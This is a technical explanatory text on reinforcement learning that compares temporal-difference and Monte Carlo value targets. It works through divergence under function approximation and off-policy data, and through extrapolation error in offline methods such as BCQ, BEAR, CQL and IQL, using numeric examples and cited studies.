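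These results depend on the choice of state. If one version of the webpage contains a misleading promise, its visitors may click often but rarely buy, and the pooled sale rate will make that version look too good. The company could remove this bias by recording the version as part of the checkout state. But visitors to different versions would then never reach the same state, and TD would give the same estimates as Monte Carlo.

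### How much accuracy can TD lose?

With function approximation, TD can settle on a worse answer than Monte Carlo even with unlimited data. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that TD(λ) with linear function approximation converges if the states come from following the policy, a guarantee that fails for off-policy data. It also bounds how much larger TD(λ)'s final error can be than that of the representable function closest to the true values, which Monte Carlo approaches with enough data.

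Let b be the root-mean-square error of the best representable function and x that of the one-step TD solution, with states weighted by how often the policy visits them. The argument has three steps:

1. The TD solution is the best fit to its own bootstrapped targets. The best representable function is the best fit to the true values, which are also the targets that the true values would produce.
2. Computing targets multiplies an error of x by at most γ, and fitting can't increase it. The TD solution is therefore within γx of the best representable function.
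3. It follows that x ≤ b + γx, so x is at most b/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, x could be up to 100 times b. A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound. Because the best fit is a projection, the two errors in step 3 are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives x² ≤ b² + γ²x². The factor is then 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1 at γ = 0.99. For general λ, the original factor is (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), and the tighter one is (1 − λγ)/√[(1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)].

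| λ, with γ = 0.99 | Original factor | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-step TD) | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 (Monte Carlo) | 1 | 1 |

Sutton and Barto also give a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but for the mean squared error. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so it allows a root-mean-square error only 10 times as large.

These factors are upper limits on the loss, which can be much smaller or zero. If the function can represent the true values exactly, b is zero and TD finds them too. In the corridor where values leaked from the wall, TD's root-mean-square error was about 2.2 times that of the best representable function, well below the limit of 7.1. In a conference version of the work, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the result "only a bound" but think it strongly suggests that a higher λ will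 usually give more accurate final values. They also note that experiments often found faster learning with λ below 1.

### Bertsekas's counterexample

*A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) shows that the loss can be severe. The example has 50 states in a row. The agent always moves from state i to state i − 1 and stops at 0, without randomness or discounting. The values are expected costs instead of rewards, and the learner must estimate the cost from state i as w × i, so it can only choose the slope w.

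If the step from state i has cost gᵢ, its TD error is gᵢ + w(i − 1) − wi = gᵢ − w. TD therefore fits the slope w to the costs of individual steps. The gradient at state i is i, so the slope settles at a weighted average of the step costs, where the step from state i has weight i. Monte Carlo fits the slope to the total cost from each state.

In the first case, the last step, from state 1, costs 1 and all other steps cost 0. In the second, the first step, from state 50, costs −49 and all other steps cost 1. The table gives the slopes and, as an example, the estimates for state 25.

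| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo slope | 0.030 | 0.94 |
| TD slope | 0.0008 | −0.96 |
| True cost from state 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Monte Carlo estimate | 0.74 | 23.5 |
| TD estimate | 0.02 | −24.0 |

In the second case, the true total cost from state i is i for every state except 50, where it is zero. Monte Carlo finds a slope close to 1, which fits 49 of the 50 states well. TD's slope is a weighted average over the steps. The step from state 50 has only 3.9% of the weight but contributes −1.92, while the other 49 steps together contribute +0.96. The resulting slope is −0.96, so TD gets the sign of the cost wrong at every state except 50.

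Bertsekas chose the costs to produce this result. Nothing in the example is random, so Monte Carlo targets have no variance and TD's main advantage is missing. Bertsekas notes that TD(λ) had worked well in practice, and that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program did better when trained with small values of λ than with large ones.

### Early results with deep networks

*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches using neural networks, mostly in games with images as input. Its Monte Carlo learner predicted only the rewards in the next 32 steps, which limited the variance but left out later rewards. The learners also chose their own actions during training, so their scores depend on exploration and control as well as the accuracy of the values.

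TD did better in simple grid worlds and in most of the Atari games. It also did clearly better when the only reward came at the end of an episode. In a task that ended when the agent found a health kit, the average final health was 75.9 for Q-learning with 20-step targets and 43.3 for Monte Carlo. But in first-person three-dimensional games, Monte Carlo matched or beat TD. In a combat game, Monte Carlo averaged 35.9 kills per episode, compared with 32.4 for 20-step Q-learning.

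The researchers suspected that Monte Carlo was better than Q-learning at training a network to interpret images, because its targets don't depend on the network's own early guesses. To test this, they trained networks with each method on the combat game under a fixed policy. They then froze the lower layers, which process the image, and retrained the top two. When they retrained the top layers with 20-step Q-learning, the score was 31.8 if the lower layers had been trained with Monte Carlo and 18.0 if they had been trained with Q-learning.

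Within the TD methods, a mixture worked best. Targets with 20 real rewards beat both much shorter and much longer ones.

### Critics for long chains of thought

Language models can learn to solve mathematics problems by writing a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and receiving a reward for a correct final answer. A common training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a critic to estimate how likely the final answer is to be correct as the text develops. PPO makes each token more or less likely according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted.

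PPO usually computes the advantage as a sum of TD errors:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the TD error at token t. Adding the advantage to V(sₜ) gives a TD(λ) target for the critic. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO with the usual λ of 0.95 failed on this kind of task. The model's responses became much shorter and its scores fell.

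They traced part of the problem to the critic's starting point. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates then rise as the response gets longer, which makes the TD errors mostly positive. Errors with the same sign add up, so early tokens, which have more of these errors ahead of them, get larger advantages, and training favors short responses.

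The other problem was the distance from the final reward to the early tokens. At λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the reward has a weight of 0.6% in the target for a token 100 steps earlier, and practically none 1,000 steps earlier. The rest of the target comes from the critic's estimates at later tokens, so the reward takes many rounds of updates to reach the early tokens.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on full returns, first on responses from a fixed policy and then during PPO, but kept λ below 1 for the policy's advantages. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% and the new method solved 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt, solved 35.8%.

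The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's target. One comparison kept the initial critic training but removed the separate values of λ, and the score fell to 29.4%. But a run that used full returns for both the critic and the policy had the same AIME scores. If the two runs used the same setup, the drop came from changing the policy's λ. With the critic trained on full returns, the policy scored 41.3% at λ = 0.95 and 41.9% at λ = 0.99, so some bootstrapping in the advantages seems to have helped.

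Full returns suit this task for two reasons. First, the only reward is +1 for a correct answer or −1 for an incorrect one, so the variance of the return can't exceed 1, however long the response is, whereas each step in Cheikhi and Russo's simulation added noise. Second, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, so two responses that differ in one token share no states after that token. With values stored in a table, C(s) would be 1 and TD would gain nothing. A neural network can still learn from similar texts, but Cheikhi and Russo's result doesn't predict how much this helps.

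### What decides between the two targets

We can combine the gain from pooling with the loss from bias in a rough formula. Suppose the data contain N visits to a state, the returns from it have variance σ², and TD's estimate has a bias of B that more data won't remove. The mean squared error is about σ²/N for Monte Carlo and B² + C(s)σ²/N for TD. TD is better when

N < [1 − C(s)]σ² / B²

In the webpage example, suppose visitors from one version buy at checkout 4% of the time and visitors from the others 5%. TD pools the sale rate across versions, so it overestimates the first version's value by about 25%. Its estimate for that version is still more accurate than the one made without bootstrapping until each version has had about 3,800 visitors.

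TD works better when data are scarce, returns are noisy, and many trajectories pass through the same states, provided the learner can represent the values well. It also suits tasks that run for a very long time or never end, because it doesn't have to wait for a complete return. Monte Carlo works better when data are plentiful, returns have little noise, or trajectories rarely meet. It is also safer when the representation omits something important or confuses states with different values. For the many tasks that fall between these cases, an n-step target or an intermediate λ can do better than either extreme.

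## When do bootstrapped values diverge?

In the walled rooms, TD settled on wrong values. When a learner combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, each update can instead make the next error larger, so that the estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad. An example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy diverges with only two states and one parameter.

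### Two states and one parameter

State s₁ always leads to s₂, and s₂ always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single parameter, w, and estimates the values as w for s₁ and 2w for s₂. Setting w to zero would make both estimates exactly right.

Suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of α = 0.1. The target for s₁ is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the TD error is 0.98 and the update raises w to 1.098. This also raises the estimate for s₂ to 2.196, and the target for s₁ becomes 2.174. The estimate has moved toward its target, but the target has moved further, and the gap is now 1.076. Each update at s₁ multiplies w by

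1 + α(2γ − 1) = 1.098

After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its initial value. It grows whenever γ is above one half, and a smaller learning rate only slows the growth.

An update at s₂ shrinks w only slightly. The target there is 1.98w and the estimate is 2w, so the update multiplies w by 1 − 4α(1 − γ) = 0.996. It takes about 23 of these updates to undo one update at s₁. On average, w shrinks only if fewer than about 4% of the updates fall on s₁.

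An agent that follows the process easily meets this condition, because it leaves s₁ after one step and never returns. After 1,000 steps, w has fallen to 2% of its starting value. Off-policy data can break the condition. Suppose s₂ has a second action that leads back to s₁, and the learner is estimating the value of always staying in s₂, so it discards transitions from s₂ back to s₁. If the behavior policy takes this second action just 10% of the time it is in s₂, 10% of the remaining transitions start in s₁, and w diverges.

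### Removing one part of the triad

Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is zero from both states. A Monte Carlo update multiplies w by 0.9 at s₁ and by 0.6 at s₂, so w goes to zero however the updates are divided between the two states.

A table can't diverge either, because changing the entry for s₁ doesn't change the entry for s₂. If the learner updates only s₁, that entry settles at 0.99 times the entry for s₂, though this value may be wrong. In general, with a learning rate of at most 1, each new entry lies between the old entry and its target, so no entry can exceed both the largest starting estimate and the largest possible return.

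The third option is to learn on-policy, which keeps the share of updates at s₁ low. Rawat's conclusion that any two parts of the triad are safe together holds for linear function approximation, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear example in which on-policy TD diverges. The policy may also change along with the values, as it does in SARSA when the agent acts on its latest estimates. Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that the weights of a linear SARSA learner may then oscillate forever but can't diverge.

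### Baird's counterexample

The best-known example of divergence comes from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995). The example has five outer states that all lead to one inner state, which leads to itself. All rewards are again zero. The learner estimates the value of outer state i as 2wᵢ + w₀ and that of the inner state as w₆ + 2w₀, so all six estimates share the weight w₀. It updates every state equally often, although an agent following the process would spend almost all its time in the inner state.

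Suppose every weight is 1 except w₆, which is 10. The outer states then have estimates of 3 and the inner state has an estimate of 12. At γ = 0.99, every target is 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 at each outer state and −0.12 at the inner one, so the five outer updates raise w₀ much more than the inner update lowers it. Updating each state once from these same starting weights, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the outer estimates to 3.80 and the inner estimate to 12.88. The TD error at each outer state increases to 8.96. If these updates continue, the weights grow without limit.

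Nothing in the example is random, so chance does not cause the divergence. Limited capacity does not cause it either, because the learner has seven weights for six states and could represent any set of values.

### Why TD does not descend a fixed objective

Gradient descent on an ordinary loss can't diverge this way if its steps are small enough, because each step lowers the loss. A TD update is a gradient step only if the target stays constant, but the update itself changes the target, so researchers call it a semi-gradient update.

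Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that TD updates aren't the gradient of any objective. A value table with two states shows why. If the updates were the gradient of a single loss, V(s₂) would affect the update at s₁ as much as V(s₁) affects the update at s₂. But when s₁ leads to s₂ and s₂ never leads to s₁, raising V(s₂) by 1 raises the TD error at s₁ by γ, while raising V(s₁) doesn't change the TD error at s₂. The two effects are equal under a reversible policy if we weight the states by how often the policy visits them, which is why Ollivier could find a loss in that case.

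Baird's remedy was the residual gradient method, which takes the gradient of the squared Bellman residual, including the target's dependence on the weights. In the two-state example, each update at s₁ multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.98² = 0.904, so w shrinks to zero with repeated updates.

The method has two drawbacks. When the function can't represent the true values, the method reaches a different solution from TD, and small residuals don't guarantee small value errors. It also needs two independent samples of the next state. In the bus engine example, the exact values gave TD errors of ±0.4655, which average to zero but have a mean square of 0.22. A learner that minimized squared TD errors from single transitions would therefore move away from the correct values, bringing the values of the two possible next states closer together. A simulator can supply a second sample, but a log of past experience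 usually can't.

### How often did deep Q-networks diverge?

DQN has all three parts of the triad, yet it learned to play many Atari games. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, investigated why by training 336 variants of it on 57 games, three times each. They varied four things:

- **The bootstrapped target.** Plain Q-learning used one network for everything, and a second version took its targets from a target network. Double Q-learning chose the next action with the main network and valued it with the target network, which reduces overestimation. A fourth version reversed these roles.
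- **The number of real rewards** before the estimate: 1, 3 or 10.
- **The size of the network**, in four steps.
- **Prioritization**, which means replaying transitions with large TD errors more often. This moves the training data further from what the current policy would visit.

The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. The researchers counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded that limit. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and 33% with the reversed version of double Q-learning. Soft divergence was least common with the two methods that took their values from a target network, at about 10% for double Q-learning. The table shows how the other choices affected plain Q-learning.

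| Choice | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 real reward, then 10 | 94%, then 21% |
| Small network, then larger ones | 53%, then 67% |
| No prioritization, then the strongest | 52%, then 77% |

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, a larger network did not behave more like a table. As Baird's example shows, extra weights don't help if the states still share some of them.

No Atari run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose above a million and then came back down to plausible values. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable parameter, u, so that the estimates were w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These estimates also grew at first and then converged to zero. The Atari runs lasted only about 20 million frames, so they don't rule out such divergence later in training.

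Agents with implausible value estimates usually played badly. But some plain Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because they still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

### Target networks slow the growth

Target networks slow divergence in the two-state example but don't prevent it, although they made a large difference in Atari. While the target network is frozen at w⁻, updates at s₁ move w toward 1.98w⁻. The next refresh copies this larger value into the target network, so w nearly doubles between refreshes. With a refresh every 100 updates, w takes about 1,400 updates to grow 11,500-fold, compared with 100 updates without a target network.

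Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, analyzes the same two states with 99% of the data on s₁. If the main network finishes fitting before each refresh of the target network, training proceeds in rounds with fixed targets. Kang shows that this changes the path of the estimates but not where they can settle, and that off-policy data can still make them diverge. In the two-state example, the estimates converge only if less than about 4% of updates are at s₁, with or without a target network.

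In a larger problem, the delay may leave time for updates at later states to correct the targets, which would explain the Atari results. The delay also slows learning, as seen in the five-state chain.

### Gradient TD corrects the update

Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008, change the update itself. They train a second function, h(s), to predict the average TD error at each state. The variant called TDC (TD with corrections) then changes the weights by

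α[δ∇V(s) − γh(s)∇V(s′)]

where δ is the TD error and ∇V is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the weights. The first term is the ordinary TD update. The second allows for the effect of the update on the target. In the two-state example, h(s₁) settles near 0.98w. The first term is then 0.98w and the correction is 0.99 × 0.98w × 2 = 1.94w, so w shrinks by a factor of 0.904 per update, just as with the residual gradient. But because h is a learned average, TDC doesn't need a second sample of the next state.

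With linear function approximation, TDC converges on off-policy data to the same solution as TD. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TDC is nearly as fast as TD, whereas the original gradient-TD method was slow. The paper extends the convergence proof to off-policy TDC with eligibility traces, which had been difficult because reweighting off-policy data can make the traces grow without bound.

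For neural networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) put a gradient-TD critic into PPO. The modified PPO clearly beat ordinary PPO on two of four simulated robot tasks, did about as well on the other two, and ran no slower. But the researchers tuned their own method and left ordinary PPO at its default settings. PPO also learns from nearly on-policy data, where divergence is less of a danger.

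Their Q-learning version is a better test, since Q-learning is off-policy. It learned from each transition as it arrived, without storing any. It beat both ordinary Q(λ) and the recent StreamQ algorithm on all five games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The best results needed a penalty that kept h small, which brings the method closer to ordinary TD. Elelimy and colleagues note that nobody has proved that TDC converges with nonlinear networks.

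Elelimy and White (2026) combined such methods with a new optimizer in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The resulting algorithms beat StreamQ and its relatives on every MinAtar game and were comparable to or better than PPO in most robot environments. The algorithms included both gradient-TD and semi-gradient methods, so the gains don't come from the gradient correction alone. According to the paper, most deep reinforcement learning algorithms still used semi-gradient updates as of November 2026.

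### Self-reinforcing growth in offline training

In the two-state example, an update at s₁ changes the next state's value twice as much as it changes the value of s₁. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, found the same mechanism in neural networks trained on fixed datasets and called it self-excitation.

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small update at one input changes the network's output at another. A matrix built from this kernel compares how far an update moves the targets with how far it moves the predictions across the whole dataset. If the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the TD errors grow. In the two-state example with updates only at s₁, the matrix is a single number, 2γ − 1 = 0.98, so the errors grow.

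In one illustration, an update at one point changed an ordinary network's output about 4.5 times as much at a distant point as at the updated point. Such networks tend to give large values to actions at the edge of the possible range, and Q-learning then selects these actions for its targets even if they rarely appear in the dataset. Raising the value of a recorded action raises the value of the extreme action even more, which raises the target again, and the cycle repeats.

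For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory predicted that the inverse of the Q-values would fall linearly and reach zero at a definite time. The researchers fitted a line to updates 450 to 500 and predicted a collapse at update 605, which is when the network failed. For Adam, a more common optimizer, the theory predicted slower growth. The values of a three-layer network grew with the cube of the number of updates, as expected.

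These results assume that the selected actions have stopped changing. The analysis doesn't cover slowly updated target networks or online learning, where new data keep changing how updates at one input affect another.

### What normalization can and cannot do

Yue and colleagues recommend layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard average and spread for each input. LayerNorm greatly reduced the effect of an update on distant points. Dropout and weight decay, two common regularization methods, did little to prevent divergence.

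LayerNorm helped most when data were scarce and made little difference with the full datasets. With only 1% of the transitions from nine simulated walking and running tasks, adding LayerNorm improved two popular offline methods. The combined score of CQL, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, rose from 50 to 300. The score of TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, rose from 70 to 228. Even 300 across nine tasks is modest, since the best earlier methods averaged above 90 per task on the full data.

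Gallici and colleagues proved that LayerNorm can make TD converge even on off-policy data, without a target network, if the network is wide enough and training includes a small penalty on large weights. Normalization helps by limiting how much an update can change its own target. Each state's features form a vector, and an update changes the state's value in proportion to the squared length of that vector. If all the vectors have the same length, the next state's value can't change by more than that. The target includes the next state's value multiplied by γ, so an update on a single transition can no longer move the target as far as it moves the state's own value.

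Several transitions together can still make the values diverge. In Baird's example, every state's vector already has the same length, √5, and the values diverge because updates from five states all increase the same weight. The weight penalty deals with this remaining instability. When Gallici and colleagues tested a network on Baird's example, LayerNorm and a small penalty together stabilized it. Most of the improvement came from LayerNorm, and the penalty made relatively little difference by itself. They advise using the penalty sparingly, because a strong one pulls all the weights toward zero whatever the true values are.

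PQN is a Q-learning algorithm that has no target network and no large store of old transitions. It reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games and matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, in about one fiftieth of the computing time. LayerNorm clearly improved its scores but wasn't the only stabilizer. PQN also learns from fresh data gathered in many copies of the game at once, and it worked best with less bootstrapping, at λ = 0.65.

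### A stable run can still be wrong

Divergence and error accumulation are different problems. In the two-state example and in Baird's, the learner could represent the true values exactly, but its estimates moved away from them. In Bertsekas's counterexample, TD converged to estimates with the wrong sign, an error that preventing divergence doesn't correct.

A small change to the two-state example shows both faults. If the step from s₁ to s₂ earns a reward of 1 and all other rewards stay zero, the true values are 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, which no choice of w can represent. The table gives the estimate for s₂ that each method converges to at γ = 0.99.

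| Share of updates at s₁ | Monte Carlo | TD | Gradient TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3% | 0.015 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3.8% | 0.020 | 61 | 61 |
| 50% | 0.4 | diverges | −2.1 |

TD is stable in the first three rows, but its estimate gets worse as the share approaches the limit of about 4%. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bounds on TD's final error don't apply here because the data are off-policy. A target network would give the same estimates as TD in these rows. With half the updates at s₁, TD diverges. Gradient TD converges, but to a negative value, even though no reward is negative.

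Divergence eventually becomes obvious because the estimates exceed any return the rewards could produce. With rewards between −1 and 1, that limit would be 100 in absolute value here, as in the Atari experiments. Every finite estimate in the table is within this limit, so checking against it would not detect any of their errors.

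## What goes wrong when bootstrapped targets are fitted to fixed data?

A learner with a fixed dataset can't test its estimates by acting on them, as an online learner can. Its bootstrapped targets often depend on the value of an action that isn't in the dataset. Researchers call an action out-of-distribution in a given state if the dataset has few or no examples of it there.

### From a missing action to a wrong target

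Suppose a hospital has records of patients who each made two visits. On the second visit, doctors gave 90% of the patients a low dose of a drug, 10% a medium dose and none a high dose. The true values are 4 for the low dose, 6 for the medium dose and 1 for the high dose, which is harmful. A network trained on these records learns the correct values for the low and medium doses, but it may extend the upward trend between them and give the high dose a value of 8.

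Q-learning then uses these estimates to value a treatment on the first visit. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the error arises as follows:

1. The target is r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a), so it needs a value for every dose on the second visit, including the high one.
2. No record contains a high dose, so its value of 8 is a guess.
3. The maximum selects this guess because it is the highest of the three values. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, but the best treatment is really worth only 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.
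4. Training moves the first visit's estimate toward 8.2, which is 1.8 too high. If there were an even earlier visit, its target would be 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 too high, even if the records showed every dose on the first two visits.
5. The learner can't prescribe the high dose and observe the result, so nothing in the data lowers the value of 8.

Online, the agent would try the high dose, see patients get worse and lower its estimate. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the mistake behind such overestimates extrapolation error, and note that overestimating can even help an online agent by leading it to explore unfamiliar actions.

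### Why the maximum favors overestimates

A guess can be too low as easily as too high. If the network had given the high dose a value of 0, the maximum would have come from another action and the target would have been correct. Q-learning passes on the guesses that are too high and drops most of the others, so errors that average zero across actions push the targets upward.

Suppose a state has ten actions with the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 too high on average. With two actions it would be 0.56 too high, and with 100 actions it would be 2.5 too high. Good data on one action hardly reduce this error. If one of the ten estimates is exact and the other nine have the same errors as before, the highest estimate is still 1.49 too high on average, and it is one of those nine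 511 times out of 512.

If every state has ten such actions, the bias builds up along the trajectory. Each target includes the next state's bias b plus another 1.54 from the maximum, so b = γ(b + 1.54). At γ = 0.99, b is about 152. Even if the individual estimates' errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the values end up about 15 too high.

Double Q-learning reduces this bias when its two networks make different errors. It helps less with the high dose, because both networks are likely to continue the same trend.

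### Early experiments with fixed datasets

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces at a robot's joints. DDPG trains a policy network to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and it uses that action in its targets. The main task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. One agent interacted with the simulator and a second agent learned only from the first one's data, under three conditions:

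- For the "final buffer" dataset, the first agent trained for one million steps and added a lot of random noise to its actions, so that the data would cover many states and actions.
- In the "concurrent" condition, the two agents trained side by side on the same data as the first agent collected them.
- For the "imitation" dataset, a fully trained agent collected one million transitions.

The second agent did much worse than the first under every condition, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The gap is most striking in the concurrent condition, where it was large in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Only the first agent could test its own overestimates. With the expert data, the second agent soon moved away from the expert's actions toward others with high extrapolated values.

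In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) explain that an action's value error is at most its Bellman error in the current round plus γ times the largest expected error in value among the next actions in the previous round. Training reduces Bellman errors only for actions in the dataset, but the next action with the largest error may not be in the dataset.

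In one test, an agent learned to control a simulated running robot from expert data. Its returns were negative while its value estimates were large and positive, and a larger dataset didn't fix this. We would expect this if the cause is actions missing from the data, since more data from the same expert would mostly repeat the same actions.

They also compared data from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. A standard algorithm often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data, which contain few mistakes. This supports their explanation, because random data cover all the actions. The datasets also contained different states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the actions.

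The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on Atari data from a single policy and found that they did worse than that policy. The methods with the highest scores also had stable value estimates.

### Keeping the target near the data

One fix is to compute the target only from actions that resemble those in the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a second network to generate such actions. It samples several, adjusts each slightly, and uses the one with the highest Q-value. In the dose example, it would generate low and medium doses, and the target would be the correct 6.4.

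If values are stored in a table, the environment is deterministic and the dataset contains complete trajectories, this approach is guaranteed to find the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. That policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from every recorded state. In the experiments, BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy on every task. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while ordinary imitation did poorly.

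Kumar and colleagues argue that a method should limit which actions the policy can take without forcing it to take them as often as the behavior policy did. A policy that had to match the doctors' frequencies would give the low dose to 90% of patients, although the records show the medium dose is better. Their method, BEAR, allows any action the behavior policy took with more than a small probability. BEAR did well on all three kinds of data, whereas BCQ mostly imitated the behavior policy, so it did poorly on random data. BEAR's scores still sometimes fell during long training runs.

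### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but adds a penalty to the TD loss. In the version that *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses, the penalty is the average Q-value of sampled actions, which may not be in the dataset, minus the average Q-value of recorded actions. Minimizing it lowers the first average and raises the second. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another common form, in which the penalty for a state is

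α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Σₐ β(a|s) Q(s, a) ]

where β(a|s) is the share of the data in which the behavior policy took action a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes hardest on the actions with the highest values. With the estimates 4, 6 and 8, the high dose receives 87% of the downward push. It also has no recorded target to hold its value up, so the value keeps falling until the maximum ignores it.

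The penalty affects recorded actions too. If the learner stores values in a table and the TD loss is half the squared error, setting the gradient to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α [ p(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 ]

where p(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). An action with a high value that is rare in the data loses the most. At α = 0.1, the medium dose falls from 6 to 5.3 and remains the best choice. At α = 1, it falls to 3.6 while the low dose rises to 4.3, so the learner prefers the wrong dose.

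*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, shows that each new policy maximizes a lower bound on its own value. A lower bound protects against overestimates, but it can be far below the true value. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reduces this pessimism by replacing the one-step target with one that uses several recorded steps. The resulting values are closer to those of the behavior policy, and this closeness already discourages unfamiliar actions.

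### Using only the actions in the data

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unseen action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts: a state value V learned from recorded actions, a Q-function trained on targets of r + γV(s′), and a policy that learns from the better recorded actions.

If V were the average Q-value of the recorded actions, this would only evaluate the behavior policy. IQL instead uses an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) fits V by minimizing the loss

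|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. When the Q-value is above V, the squared error has weight τ, and when it is below V, the weight is 1 − τ. As *HOFLON* (2025) explains, τ = 0.5 gives ordinary regression to the average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the data.

In the dose example, V is the point where the weighted pulls from the two recorded doses balance:

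τ × 0.1 × (6 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × (V − 4)

V is 4.41 at τ = 0.7, still close to the average of 4.2, and 5.83 at τ = 0.99. A τ near 1 brings V closer to the best recorded value but makes it depend heavily on a few records, so an error in one high Q-value affects it more. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds a new method on IQL's value learning, still gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

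The table shows each method's target for the first visit. The support constraint here is a rule like BEAR's, which allows only the two recorded doses.

| Method | Value of the second visit | Target for the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 8 | 8.2 |
| Average of recorded actions | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Support constraint | 6 | 6.4 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
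| IQL, τ = 0.99 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The support constraint gives the correct target because the example assumes accurate estimates for both recorded doses. In practice, the learner must decide how rare an action can be before its estimate is too unreliable to use. All these targets are still bootstrapped, so errors in the values of recorded actions pass back to earlier states.

IQL also avoids unseen actions during policy extraction, the step that turns the learned values into a policy. The policy imitates recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]) (*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, 2025). The setting β controls how strongly the policy favors better actions. The policy would never give the high dose, and it would give the medium dose to 45% of patients at β = 1 and 98% at β = 3.

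### Does the problem disappear without bootstrapping?

Overestimates of unseen actions can do harm both when the learner computes targets and when it chooses actions. The early experiments changed both at once, so they can't show how much of the harm came from bootstrapping. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed tests to separate the two effects.

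In the basic setup, an active agent played Atari games and learned by double Q-learning, while a passive agent trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The agents differed only in their initial weights. The passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games.

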